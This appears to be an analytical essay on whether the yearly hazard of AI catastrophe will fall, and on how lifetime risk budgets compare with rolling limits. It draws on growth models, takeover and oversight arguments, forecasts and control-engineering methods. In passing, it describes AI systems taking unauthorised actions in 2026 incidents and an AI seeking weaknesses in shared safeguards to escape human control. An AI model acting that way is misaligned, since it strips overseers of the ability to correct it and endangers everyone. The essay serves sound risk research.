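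A single gamble illustrates why γ matters. A planner can keep consumption at today's level forever, in complete safety, or accept a one-time risk of immediate extinction in exchange for permanently higher consumption. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting under Trammell and Aschenbrenner's utility function and their estimate that a year of life is now worth about four times a year's consumption. These figures apply to this simplified choice and are not results from Jones's model.

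| γ | For ten times the consumption | For unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 37% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% |

When γ is above 1, extra consumption can add only a limited amount of utility, which caps the total risk that a planner would accept over all time. At γ = 1.5, unlimited consumption gives at most one and a half times the utility of present consumption. The planner takes a gamble only if it is worth at least as much as refusing it, so the chance of surviving all the gambles cannot fall below two thirds, however many there are. Such a planner would eventually leave a renewable risk allowance unused.

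This reasoning holds only if stopping development is safe. In Jones's models, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe them, risk comes from developing new technology and ends when development ends. With γ above 1, the planner advances to a finite level of technology and then stops. If existing technology also carries a state risk, stopping no longer ends the danger, and the planner may prefer to continue. Much of the apparent disagreement between Jones's caution and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's support for growth therefore comes from their assumptions about how much risk remains after development stops.

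Growiec and Prettner also ask how much extinction risk a planner would accept for faster growth, focusing on an AI takeover. They find that the planner would pay large amounts to reduce even a low probability of extinction, and might refuse to develop AI that can replace all human labour if the risk cannot be eliminated. The gains from AI can outweigh the loss only if utility can grow without limit, and even then the planner would pay a great deal for safety.

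Growiec and Prettner include cases in which extinction comes some time after the takeover, from a risk that has been building up in the background. If such a hazard rises with output and output keeps growing, the cumulative hazard is infinite. For example, if the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption and consumption grows by a steady percentage, the hazard goes up by the same amount every year. Greater wealth could reverse this rise, as in the Kuznets curve, only if people still controlled x and could spend on safety. But Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible and to end human control over what the AI does.

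### Safety research during a rapid AI takeoff

Most growth models describe choices over decades or centuries. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) instead models an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. A company divides its computing power, or compute, among research that makes AI more capable, research that makes it safer, and service to customers. A regulator wants to minimise the probability that humans permanently lose control, without costing customers too much or delaying progress too long.

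Gan's hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the AI. The term h(F) is a state risk that accrues each month at that level of capability, and k(F) is a transition risk for each further gain. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Adding about 0.69 to S halves every later hazard.

The probability of catastrophe at full speed is an input to Gan's model. He sets it at 75%, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25%. He assumes that half of the hazard is state risk and that three quarters of it comes in the second half of the capability range. In the same worked example, stricter safety rules reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match, so the model assumes that safety research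 works well.

At full speed, safety research gets 5% of compute and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If customers give up enough compute to raise safety's share to a constant 14.8%, the probability falls to 57.7%. The best schedule Gan found without changing capability research lowers it to 51.0%. Customers give up the same amount overall, but safety gets more than a third of compute at the start, and its share returns to 5% halfway through the capability range. In the lower-risk case, where the probability at full speed is 25%, the constant share reduces it to 16.3% and the early effort to 13.8%.

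Early safety work does better because the knowledge protects against all the danger still to come, and because customers lose less from it while AI systems are weaker and compute is scarcer. In the growth models, by contrast, societies shift towards safety later, as they get richer. Gan attributes the difference to three of his assumptions: the regulator gives equal weight to services at every date, the danger ends with the takeoff, and safety research depends on its share of compute rather than the absolute amount. All his schedules still leave a risk far above a limit of 1% in ten years.

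In Gan's model, slower progress gives safety researchers more time before AI reaches each level, but it also prolongs the state risk while AI stays at that level. Under his main assumptions, moving some compute from capability research to safety, which slows progress, reduces the hazard more than taking the same compute from customers. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as he assumes, taking the compute from customers would reduce the hazard more, because the extra months of exposure from a slowdown would outweigh the extra knowledge.

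In the main version, the hazard drops to zero when AI reaches its highest level, because Gan assumes that AI still under control by then can help make its successors safe. He also tests cases in which the hazard continues. If the state risk initially persists at a quarter of its final rate, a near-constant allocation of 14.5% of compute to safety leaves an 84.7% chance of catastrophe. If it persists at the full rate, the chance is 99.3%.

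Even in those cases, he assumes that safety knowledge keeps growing, and with his main estimate of productivity, the remaining hazard halves about every eight months. The cumulative hazard is therefore finite, so there is some chance of surviving forever. If safety knowledge stopped growing while dangerous AI stayed in use, the hazard would stop falling too, and catastrophe would be certain for the same reason as under permanent stagnation.

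## Whether the hazard from AI will fall

In the economic models, the hazard falls only if safety measures keep working as technology advances. This may not hold for AI, because safeguards that contain today's systems may fail against more capable ones, and developers may use every gain in safety to build something more dangerous. But most of the danger may lie in a single transition, after which AI systems could help people prevent later catastrophes.

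### Fallible safeguards and recurring danger

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI for the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers might keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, or governments might ban the research needed to build such AI. If AI does become that powerful, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that try. Cappelen and colleagues call this last possibility oversight, and most of their argument for a lasting hazard is directed against it.

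They argue that most safety techniques depend on bottlenecks that can fail. A human supervisor can miss a warning, a shutdown switch can fail, and a programmer can make a mistake in the monitoring software. This is a good reason to think that the hazard is always above zero, but it doesn't establish a hazard floor, because a positive hazard can shrink fast enough that its total over all time is finite. A floor requires the chance that all the safeguards fail to stay above some fixed positive level. That could happen if every plan relied on the same few human checks and people never became more careful. Engineers could keep adding safeguards, but new ones help much less if they share a weakness with the old ones. An AI system whose goals conflicted with human control would have reason to look for such a weakness.

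Surviving for thousands of years also requires near-perfect reliability. For a 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years, the hazard must average no more than about 1 in 28,000 a year. If 1,000 AI systems carried equal and independent risks, each could contribute only about 1 in 28 million a year. A limit of 1% in any ten years is far too loose, because constant risk at that limit would leave about a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 years.

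Cappelen and colleagues say that small risks tend to accumulate in this way unless they are perfectly correlated. That is a reasonable warning for the next few thousand years, but it doesn't make catastrophe certain in the long run, because imperfectly correlated risks can still add up to a finite total.

An optimist can reply that more capable AI will also be better at making AI safe. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this may keep safety ahead of danger most of the time, but they expect that new capabilities will occasionally appear that existing safeguards can't handle. Over a long enough time, they argue, these dangerous episodes will make destruction likely.

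Whether that follows depends on how dangerous the later episodes are. The table shows the chance of surviving a series of episodes when the first carries a 2% risk, under three assumptions about the risk of the later ones.

| Risk in successive episodes | Survival after 30 episodes | After 300 episodes | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every time | 54.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 2%, then 10% smaller each time | 82.5% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
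| 2%, 1%, 0.67%, 0.5% and so on (2% divided by the episode number) | 92.3% | 88.2% | 0 |

An episode every century would mean 30 in 3,000 years, and one every decade would mean 300. So how often episodes occur matters a great deal for the next few thousand years, but it makes no difference to survival over all time as long as they never stop.

Cappelen and colleagues give some reason to expect the risk per episode to stay high. AI systems may keep improving without limit, old safety techniques may not work on more powerful systems, and safety research may fall further behind if capabilities grow exponentially. These points make the first row of the table plausible, but they don't rule out the second. Researchers might learn something general from each episode, such as how to test for unknown capabilities before releasing a system. The number of dangerous capabilities might also be finite,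 in which case the episodes would eventually end, leaving only any remaining state risk.

Developers may also have little interest in letting the hazard fall very far. Cappelen and colleagues point out that when AI systems prove safe, researchers go on to build more powerful ones. A developer with a perfectly controlled system could probably give up a little control for a large gain in power, and over many years the temptation might be overwhelming. Even if a system meant humanity no harm and simply left for space, AI companies would go back to building systems they could use.

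This point supports the premise that people will keep using the risk a limit allows. If developers trade away safety whenever the hazard is below a constant limit, the hazard will stay near that limit. But people don't always behave like this. By Russell's account, the nuclear industry greatly reduced its meltdown risk and did not give up all of that improvement to make reactors cheaper. Nuclear companies faced strict regulators and a frightened public, though, and AI companies might not.

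A ban on more powerful AI could break the pattern, but it would have to last for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the likelier ways a ban could come about, since it could persuade governments of the danger and give them something obvious to prohibit. They also observe that accidents such as the *Hindenburg* fire have restricted technologies before, but never for anything like a thousand years.

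If accidents are what lead to a ban, preventing small ones could make a catastrophe more likely. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because no city is lost, nobody restricts the research, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since accidents do real harm and any one of them may do little to bring about a ban. But years of successful safety work could reduce the yearly number of accidents while the hazard rises.

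Cappelen and colleagues treat the danger differently when they estimate its overall probability. They compare the four ways of surviving to four coins that humanity tosses in turn until one lands on survival. If each has a 50% chance of success after the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. It is about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

These figures leave out what happens after the first few thousand years. Suppose oversight has a constant hazard that gives it a 50% chance of lasting 3,000 years. It then has a 25% chance of lasting 6,000 years and about a 0.1% chance of lasting 30,000. If the other three ways of surviving last forever once they succeed, the chance of eventual destruction is 12.5% instead of 6.25%. A persistent hazard makes catastrophe certain only if the world depends on oversight forever.

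### A single transition to lasting safety

In *The Precipice*, Ord says humanity should aim for "existential security", a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. The time of perils hypothesis holds that humanity will reach this condition if it gets through the present period. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes the hypothesis as important among people concerned with existential risk.

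A very low hazard can still make catastrophe certain, as these three paths show.

| Risk per century | Survival over 1,000 years | Over 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 10.7% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 63.9% | 23.5% | 0 |
| 20%, then half as much in each later century | 65.1% | 65.0% | 65.0% |

The second path is a time of perils. If humanity survives the first two centuries, it can expect to last about another million years, which is enough for most purposes. But only the third path gives any chance of surviving forever, because its hazard never stops falling. Surviving forever therefore requires institutions or technologies that keep improving, or a world in which AI catastrophe has become impossible.

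David Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that the expectation of a steep fall in risk lacks good support. People who believe that risk is high today usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so their reasoning suggests that risk will rise. To expect a steep fall instead, they need to explain how humanity will soon learn to manage these dangers.

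One explanation for why the risk would fall is that humanity will become wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that people had gained power much faster than wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity as a whole can acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals change little. Thorstad replies that neither says much about why this should happen or how it would reduce the risk so much and so quickly. Unity would make governments care about everyone's safety, not only their own citizens'. But a country with 5% of the world's people already cares about a twentieth of humanity, so he calculates that unity could make the problem at most twenty times as important to it. He also suspects that voters would reject a government much more patient than they are.

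The twentyfold figure is an estimate of how much more a united world would care, and the hazard might not fall by the same factor. If it did, from 20% to 1% a century, the mean wait for catastrophe would lengthen from about 500 years to about 10,000, which is still much shorter than on the second path in the table.

Thorstad also doubts that growing wealth will bring enough safety, partly because each country would rather let others pay for it. Finally, he considers the argument that settlements on other planets would protect humanity from any single disaster, though a hostile AI system might reach them all. New safety technology can also create new dangers. His example is research on deflecting asteroids, which Ord and others think unwise because people could use the same methods to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

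In a footnote, however, Thorstad sets aside the argument most relevant here, which is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other danger. He says the question is too difficult to settle in one paper. He therefore shows that people have not given good reasons to expect wisdom, wealth or space travel to reduce the hazard steeply, but he leaves open whether AI would.

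*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is a single trial, not a state risk that people run again and again. Either such a system is impossible, or people build it and find out whether they survive. If it is benign, it might also neutralise the other existential risks.

The reply is right that a single trial doesn't accumulate risk as a yearly hazard does, but surviving the first superintelligent system ends the danger only if that success makes all later attempts safe or stops them. If ten developers each built such a system, and each system carried a 10% risk given that the earlier ones had gone well, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 35%. If new systems kept coming at the same risk, that chance would fall toward zero.

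A single benign AI in charge of the world could make the hazard fall, but whether this would avoid catastrophe depends on what counts as one. If catastrophe includes the permanent loss of human control over AI, then irreversibly handing over control is itself a catastrophe, however kindly the AI behaves. Cappelen and colleagues use a looser standard. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI governs and leaves people free in their personal lives. A benign ruler could be a success by that standard, but its protection would have to be permanent, as *Extinction risk and longtermism* acknowledges, and a single ruler is also a single point of failure.

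AI systems could also help without taking charge, for example by finding flaws in other AI systems or checking that developers obey the rules. People would keep the power to correct mistakes, but new systems would keep arriving, so the hazard would fall only if defences improved faster than the dangers grew. In that case, the disagreement with Cappelen and colleagues is about how quickly the risk shrinks from one dangerous episode to the next, which nobody has measured.

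Humanity's long survival shows that the hazard was very low for most of history. If it is high now, it could stay high, keep rising, fluctuate or return to a low level. Each of these possibilities needs an argument, not only the last, which is the time of perils hypothesis. Temporary danger is not unusual, since a person's risk of death often rises sharply during an illness or an operation and then falls again. But illnesses end for known biological reasons, and there is no comparable reason to expect AI to become safe.

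Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who expect the hazard to fall, while Cappelen and colleagues put it on those who expect humanity to survive. But a weak argument that the hazard will fall is not evidence that it will persist, so someone unsure which will happen should give some credence to each.

### What dated forecasts imply

Forecasts for several dates can show whether forecasters expect the hazard to fall. If they put the chance of an event at 1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, the chance of no event between those dates, given none before 2050, is 0.97/0.99, or about 98%. The remaining risk of about 2%, spread over 50 years, implies a yearly hazard of about 0.04%.

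*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) estimates the yearly risk from pandemics using forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 170 participants were subject experts and half were superforecasters (people with a strong record in short-term forecasting), and they could revise their predictions after debating them. One question was about a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. The experts' median answers imply a yearly risk of 0.18% up to 2030, 0.35% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05% from 2050 to 2100.

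That pattern fits a time of perils, although the event is recoverable. Clancy treats the pattern as weak evidence because most of the changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, and only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity.

The tournament also asked about AI causing human extinction, which it defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The median superforecaster put the probability at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The median expert on AI gave 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%. The same conversion gives these yearly hazards:

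| Interval | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2030 to 2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 2050 to 2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

The superforecasters' hazard rises throughout, while the experts' hazard peaks before 2050 and then falls by a little under a third. Both stay below the 1 in 1,000 a year that a limit of 1% in any ten years allows. But they cover only extinction, so including the risk of a permanent loss of control that left most people alive would raise them.

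The trend is hard to interpret. The medians for 2050 and 2100 may come from different people, so the hazard calculated from them may not match what any forecaster believed. The hazard could also rise because forecasters expected dangerous AI to arrive late in the century, rather than because they expected it to remain dangerous. The forecasts also predate the release of ChatGPT, and people who have seen AI's progress since then might answer very differently.

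Even if the experts' figures are exactly right, they don't settle whether catastrophe is certain in the long run. If their hazard for 2050 to 2100 continues unchanged after 2100, catastrophe is eventually certain, with a mean wait of about 2,600 years. If the hazard instead keeps falling at the rate implied by the last two intervals, about 1% a year, the total probability of extinction over all time is only about 6%. The forecasts up to 2100 are the same in both cases. The tournament's questions on AI extinction stop at that date, and few surveys cover later ones.

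Individual estimates vary much more. Torres, an ethicist at Case Western Reserve University, cites Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10 within 100 years and an estimate of above 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI. A very high estimate need not imply a lasting hazard. If Yudkowsky's figure describes one transition, and the danger ends for anyone who survives it, humanity could have up to a 5% chance of surviving forever. A permanent hazard, even one as small as one in a million a year, leaves no chance of surviving forever.

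### Incidents and developers' ratings in 2026

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had taken unauthorised actions. People recovered from these failures, so counting them doesn't give the rate of catastrophe. To estimate that rate from the count, as Hellman tried to do for nuclear war, an analyst would need to know what fraction of such failures end in catastrophe. If there were twenty failures a year and one in 20,000 ended in catastrophe, the hazard would be 0.1% a year. If one in 20 million did, the hazard would be 0.0001% a year. An analyst couldn't tell which fraction was right from a record of recoverable failures alone.

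The number of incidents is not a good measure of the trend either. It can rise because agents have become more dangerous, because companies run more of them, or because investigators have become better at detecting incidents. The systems also change from month to month, so a failure in one model may be weak evidence about its successor. The incidents still show that developers' controls can fail in practice, which fits the claim about fallible bottlenecks.

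Anthropic rates the overall alignment risk of its models, roughly the risk that they act against their developers' intentions, in the system cards it publishes with them. The rating rose from "very low" in July 2026 to "low" in September, but two ratings are too few to show a trend. They are also Anthropic's judgement of its own products, with no probability attached.

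## Which budget designs work if the hazard never falls

The evidence doesn't settle whether the hazard from AI will fall, so a rule for limiting it should also make sense if the hazard never falls. The obvious alternative to a constant rolling-period limit is a lifetime budget, which caps the total probability of catastrophe over all time.

We can compare such rules by asking whether people can obey them at every date, whether they deliver the lifetime tolerance claimed for them, and whether they provide for the day the allowance runs out. A constant limit of 1% in any ten years does well on the first and third, because people can obey it for as long as they can hold the risk to 1%, and the allowance never runs out. But it can't guarantee any lifetime tolerance below 100%.

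### Three ways to spend a 10% budget

Suppose a society will accept at most a 10% chance of AI catastrophe over all time, and allows 1% of risk in the first decade. The simplest schedule allows 1% in every decade until the budget is gone, which takes just under 105 years. After that, it permits no risk. If any AI system still in use has even a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, people must then shut it down or break the rule.

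A shrinking allowance avoids this sudden stop. Eubanks gives a convenient formula for one that shrinks by the same fraction each time. If p is the chance of surviving the first decade, and the risk in each decade is b times the risk in the one before, the chance of surviving forever is

p^(1/(1 − b)).

If p is 99% and long-run survival is 90%, b is about 0.905, so the allowance has to shrink by about 9.5% each decade. (Strictly, b multiplies the logarithm of the survival probability, but the difference is negligible for risks this small.)

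The allowance can also fall as the inverse square of time, for example 1/10² (1%) in the first decade, 1/11² in the second, 1/12² in the third and so on. The chance of surviving forever is the product of the chances of surviving each decade, and the terms of that product cancel to leave exactly 90%.

| Risk allowed in the decade that starts in | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 100 | Year 500 | Year 1,000 |
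|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant until spent | 1% | 1% | 0.48% | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric (9.5% less each decade) | 1% | 0.90% | 0.37% | 0.0067% | 0.00004% |
| Inverse-square | 1% | 0.83% | 0.25% | 0.028% | 0.0083% |

The inverse-square schedule is stricter than the geometric one for about 250 years and looser after that. A steeper version, which allowed a quarter of the first decade's risk in the second decade and a ninth in the third, would permit more at first, but to use the whole 10% it would have to allow 6.3% in the first decade, far above the 1% limit.

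Neither shrinking schedule ever reaches zero, so people could in principle keep taking some risk forever, but the amount allowed soon becomes tiny. By year 1,000, the geometric schedule allows a risk of about 4 in 10 million per decade.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they test a series of hypotheses without knowing how many there will be, and want to limit the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false positive in the series. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) describes the same choice between schedules. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among n tests leaves nothing for test n + 1, but if the shares are proportional to 1/i^1.6, where i is the number of the test, there is always some left. The first test then gets 2.2%, the tenth 0.055% and the hundredth 0.0014%.

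This method, known as alpha-spending, works however the tests depend on one another, according to *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024). However, later tests detect very little. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) includes a proof that, in a simple model with shares of this kind, the expected number of discoveries is finite even if the testing never ends. A lifetime budget for AI could have a similar drawback. If the most useful systems are also the riskiest, the first few generations might get most of the benefit that the budget will ever allow.

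But a statistician can meet any limit, however small, by not announcing a discovery. People may have no comparable way to reduce the hazard from AI to the level a schedule requires.

### Adding a hazard floor

Suppose nobody can reduce the hazard below 0.01% per decade, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. This might happen if the world depends on AI systems whose safeguards always have some chance of failing together. The table assumes people take all the risk each schedule allows until the allowance drops below this floor, and then take only the risk they can't avoid.

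| Schedule | Allowance drops below the floor | Chance of catastrophe by then | 10% budget is gone | Survival over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant until spent | Year 105 | 10% | Year 105 | 82% |
| Geometric | About year 460 | 9.9% | About year 565 | 82% |
| Inverse-square | About year 910 | 9.1% | About year 1,900 | 83% |

The geometric schedule becomes impossible to obey after about 460 years. The inverse-square schedule lasts about twice as long because the risk it allows falls more slowly in later years. Even a society that never exceeded the unavoidable risk would use up a 10% budget in about 10,500 years.

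No cleverer schedule can avoid this, because a hazard floor makes catastrophe certain in the long run whatever the rule permits. With a floor of f per decade, a lifetime budget of B must be broken within about

ln(1 − B) / ln(1 − f)

decades. With the floor at 0.01% per decade, a 50% budget lasts at most about 69,000 years and a 99% budget about 460,000. Every lifetime budget below 100% eventually becomes impossible to obey.

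This applies only if the floor is permanent. A hazard that keeps shrinking fast enough can still fit within a lifetime budget.

Any lifetime budget will eventually fail if the hazard never drops below some fixed level above zero, so what happens after that matters a great deal. Control engineers have studied a version of this problem, in which a random disturbance leaves a controller with no action that keeps a machine within all its limits. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) proposes relaxing the limits in that case by the smallest amount that allows some action to satisfy them.

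A similar provision for AI would require people to keep the risk as low as they can once they can't meet the schedule. The last column of the table assumes that they do, and all three schedules then give about the same chance of surviving 10,000 years. If people instead granted themselves another 10% on the same terms each time the budget ran out, the constant schedule would become a permanent risk of 1% per decade, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be 0.0043%. Compared with that, the choice between a geometric and an inverse-square schedule makes hardly any difference.

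The weak point of this provision is that somebody has to decide how low the risk can go, and developers would have an interest in claiming that the floor is high. If they persuaded a regulator that the floor was 0.1% per decade when it was 0.01%, and ran the higher risk, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would drop from about 82% to about a third.

### Budgets that renew or discount

People sometimes call a limit a budget even though it never runs out. One example comes from data privacy. In 2016 Apple announced that it would collect some user data under differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to hide what any one person contributed. A number called ε, the privacy loss, bounds how much taking part can raise a person's risk. The losses from separate contributions add up.

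Apple didn't publish its values of ε, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked them out by running and decompiling the software (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017). Each item a device sent to Apple had a privacy loss of only 1 or 2, but the system permitted a total loss of up to 16 a day across the first four uses Apple had announced, which included emoji and newly typed words. The allowance renewed daily, so the permitted total after a year was 5,840.

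The bound on the added risk grows as e to the power ε, so one day's allowance of ε = 16 permits an increase by a factor of up to about 9 million, and a year's allowance offers almost no guarantee. These are maximums, and users' actual loss may have been much smaller. For instance, one of the four uses didn't yet work on Macs, which reduced the maximum there to 6 a day.

Apple's system also let unused allowance accumulate. In an example from Tang and colleagues, someone types no emoji for 20 days and then types two in each of ten languages. The device can send ten of them in one report and the other ten the next day, although the normal emoji allowance is one a day. A rolling-period limit on AI risk is stricter because unused allowance expires. If developers could save it up, then after a century without any risk they could take a risk of almost 10% at once.

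Tang and colleagues called for sensible limits on both the daily loss and the loss over a device's lifetime. They also found that a test version of Apple's next phone software had raised the permitted daily loss by at least 29, without announcement. Whoever runs a budget can usually change it, and a schedule for AI risk would have to stay in place for centuries despite that.

Discounting is another way to make a budget last forever. Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, consider a system subject to random disturbances that have no maximum size. A controller may then be unable to rule out a breach of the system's limits, much as people facing a hazard floor can't rule out a catastrophe. Their solution is to multiply the probability of a breach k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is below 1, and to cap the total over the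 whole infinite future:

P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + γ³P₃ + … ≤ e.

Here Pₖ is the probability of a breach at step k, and e is the cap. Distant breaches count for so little that the total can stay finite even if their probability never falls. A later paper, *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2020), uses the same form of constraint.

Under this formula, with γ at 0.9 per decade, a constant AI hazard of 1% per decade gives a discounted total of 1%/(1 − 0.9), or 10%. A regulator could therefore announce a 10% discounted budget, and a constant hazard of 1% per decade would satisfy it forever, but the chance of surviving forever would be zero. The total is only 10% because the formula gives a catastrophe in 500 years about 0.5% of the weight of one today. Engineers may have good reason to give distant breaches little weight if the system can recover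 from them, but calling the discounted total a lifetime tolerance would be misleading when the event is terminal.

### CENTRY's risk budget

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a risk budget specifically for AI, with a separate budget for the risk from each of three components: a system's data, its hardware and its model. Their software would monitor how a deployed system behaves, estimate the risk from each component, and intervene when an estimate gets too high, for example by limiting the system's computing power or requiring human approval for risky decisions.

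These budgets limit current risk, not cumulative risk. Banerjee and Raju define risk as the expected harm over a specified period and require each component's risk to stay within its budget at every time step. Risk taken earlier does not reduce the budget. If the steps were years and the budget equalled the expected harm from a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, a developer could run that risk every year without exceeding the budget. In the long run, this has the same effect as a constant rolling-period limit.

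Banerjee and Raju also prove guarantees for longer periods, but only about staying within the budget. One gives a high probability that no component will exceed its budget during the next T steps, given what is known at the start. The guarantee then applies afresh to later sets of T steps. If the chance of a breach were 1% in each of 100 successive periods, the chance of at least one breach would be about 63%. Another result, which covers the infinite future, shows that any excess over the budget shrinks toward zero if the system removes, on average, at least a fixed fraction of it at every step. A system that always stays within the budget has no excess to remove, so it could meet this condition while its cumulative risk of catastrophe kept growing forever.

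They also bound the total excess that accumulates between the detection of a breach and its containment. Risk within the budget adds nothing to this total either, and the measure is of little use for a catastrophe that nobody can contain.

Expected harm also puts many small, likely harms on the same scale as a tiny chance of extinction, so reducing the small harms could allow more catastrophic risk within the same budget. Banerjee and Raju make their guarantees conditional on assumptions, such as well-calibrated estimates, that they say a developer must check for each deployment. Checking the estimates would be very hard for terminal events, because there is no record of past cases to compare them with.

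### Whether survived risk still counts

Under all the lifetime schedules above, risk that people have already survived still counts against the budget. The constant schedule therefore allows no more risk after 105 years, even if no catastrophe has happened.

One can reasonably ask why risk already survived should still count against the budget. A driver who has spent forty years on dangerous roads has survived a lot of risk, but that is no reason for her to stop driving. Her decision should depend on the danger and benefits of her next journey. Similarly, if a 10% risk from AI was worth taking in year 0, it should be worth taking in year 105, provided the benefits and dangers are the same.

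But people in year 210 can say the same, and so can people in year 315. If each generation starts a new 10% budget once the last is used up, the chance of surviving ten budgets is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and it approaches zero as more budgets are added. The founders, who wanted a total risk of at most 10%, could have foreseen this. To keep to that limit, they would need a commitment that their successors honor even when it no longer looks worthwhile. Without that commitment, developers can expect a new allowance whenever the old one runs out, so they have less reason to prepare to work without one.

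Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, show how a risk budget works for a machine on a mission of fixed length, such as a vehicle avoiding obstacles. An engineer can limit the probability of a collision at each moment or, more meaningfully, over the whole mission. Partway through, the probability of finishing safely may be higher or lower than it was at the start, but Wang and Gros prove that on average it doesn't fall below the original target, if missions that have already failed count as zero.

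The AI budget works the same way. After five decades at 1% risk each, the chance of having survived is 95.1%. Survivors who keep to the original 10% budget have a 94.6% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, so the total chance of survival, as seen from the beginning, is still 90% (95.1% × 94.6%). Their chance is better than the founders' was because they have already lived through part of the risk. If they use that improvement to justify a fresh 10% risk, the total chance drops to 85.6%.

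Wang and Gros still let the controller choose a new plan at every step, provided that the new plan's probability of finishing safely is at least a set fraction of the old plan's from the same position. The probability of completing the whole mission safely is then at least the first plan's probability multiplied by all of these fractions. If the first plan is 95% safe and the target is 90%, the fractions must multiply to at least 0.947. The controller can always comply by keeping the old plan.

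For AI, this would let later generations revise the schedule as they learn more, as long as they didn't make the future much more dangerous than it would be under the existing schedule. It works only if the first schedule is achievable. If the hazard can never fall below some level above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain under any schedule, so there is no long-run safety to preserve.

Statisticians have also found a case in which part of a budget need not be used. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* describes a method proposed by Tian and Ramdas, called adaptive spending, which aims to use the budget only for tests in which a false positive was possible. A test of a real effect can't produce a false positive, so it should use none of the budget. The method's guarantee requires the test results to be independent.

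An AI regulator might similarly add a system's risk back to the budget if the system turned out to have been harmless all along. This would keep the lifetime promise only if the original limit had applied to the risk calculated as if the system were dangerous. The proof of harmlessness would also have to come from something other than the absence of a catastrophe, because a system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a decade will cause none in that decade 99% of the time.

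The forward-looking argument is a sensible way to decide whether a risk is worth taking, but accepting it is a reason to reject lifetime budgets altogether. It doesn't support a rule that is supposed to limit total risk to 10% over all time and then resets the count to zero.

### Options with a permanent floor

People can still set a survival target for a finite period. If the risk can't be reduced below 0.01% per decade, a 90% chance of survival is achievable over any period up to about 10,500 years. Over 1,000 years, this minimum risk uses up about 1 of the 10 percentage points of risk that the target allows, which leaves about 9 for everything else.

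The risk permitted in each step has to shrink as the whole period gets longer. A simple method described by Wang and Gros divides the total permitted risk by the number of steps. For a 10% total, this gives 0.1% per decade over 1,000 years and 0.01% per decade over 10,000, which is already the floor. As the number of steps grows, the limit on each step approaches zero. Wang and Gros consider this method too cautious for long missions because it ignores that failures at successive moments tend to occur together.

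A finite target needs a fixed end date. Wang and Gros plan for a period that gets shorter as the mission goes on, and they leave planning periods that move forward with time for later work. If a society always looked 1,000 years ahead and allowed itself a fresh 10% risk each time, its target would become a rolling-period limit again. But with a fixed date, people near the end could use up whatever risk the budget still allows and leave dangerous systems to those who come after, so the rule would also need to limit the hazard that remains at the end.

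A society could also keep a constant limit and state openly what it implies. For a limit of 1% in any ten years, the society might say that the mean wait for catastrophe is about 1,000 years if people use the limit in full, and about 100,000 years if they hold the risk to the floor of 0.01% per decade. People can always obey such a limit if it is no lower than the floor. The society would make no false claim about the lifetime total, though its figures would be only as good as the risk estimates behind them.

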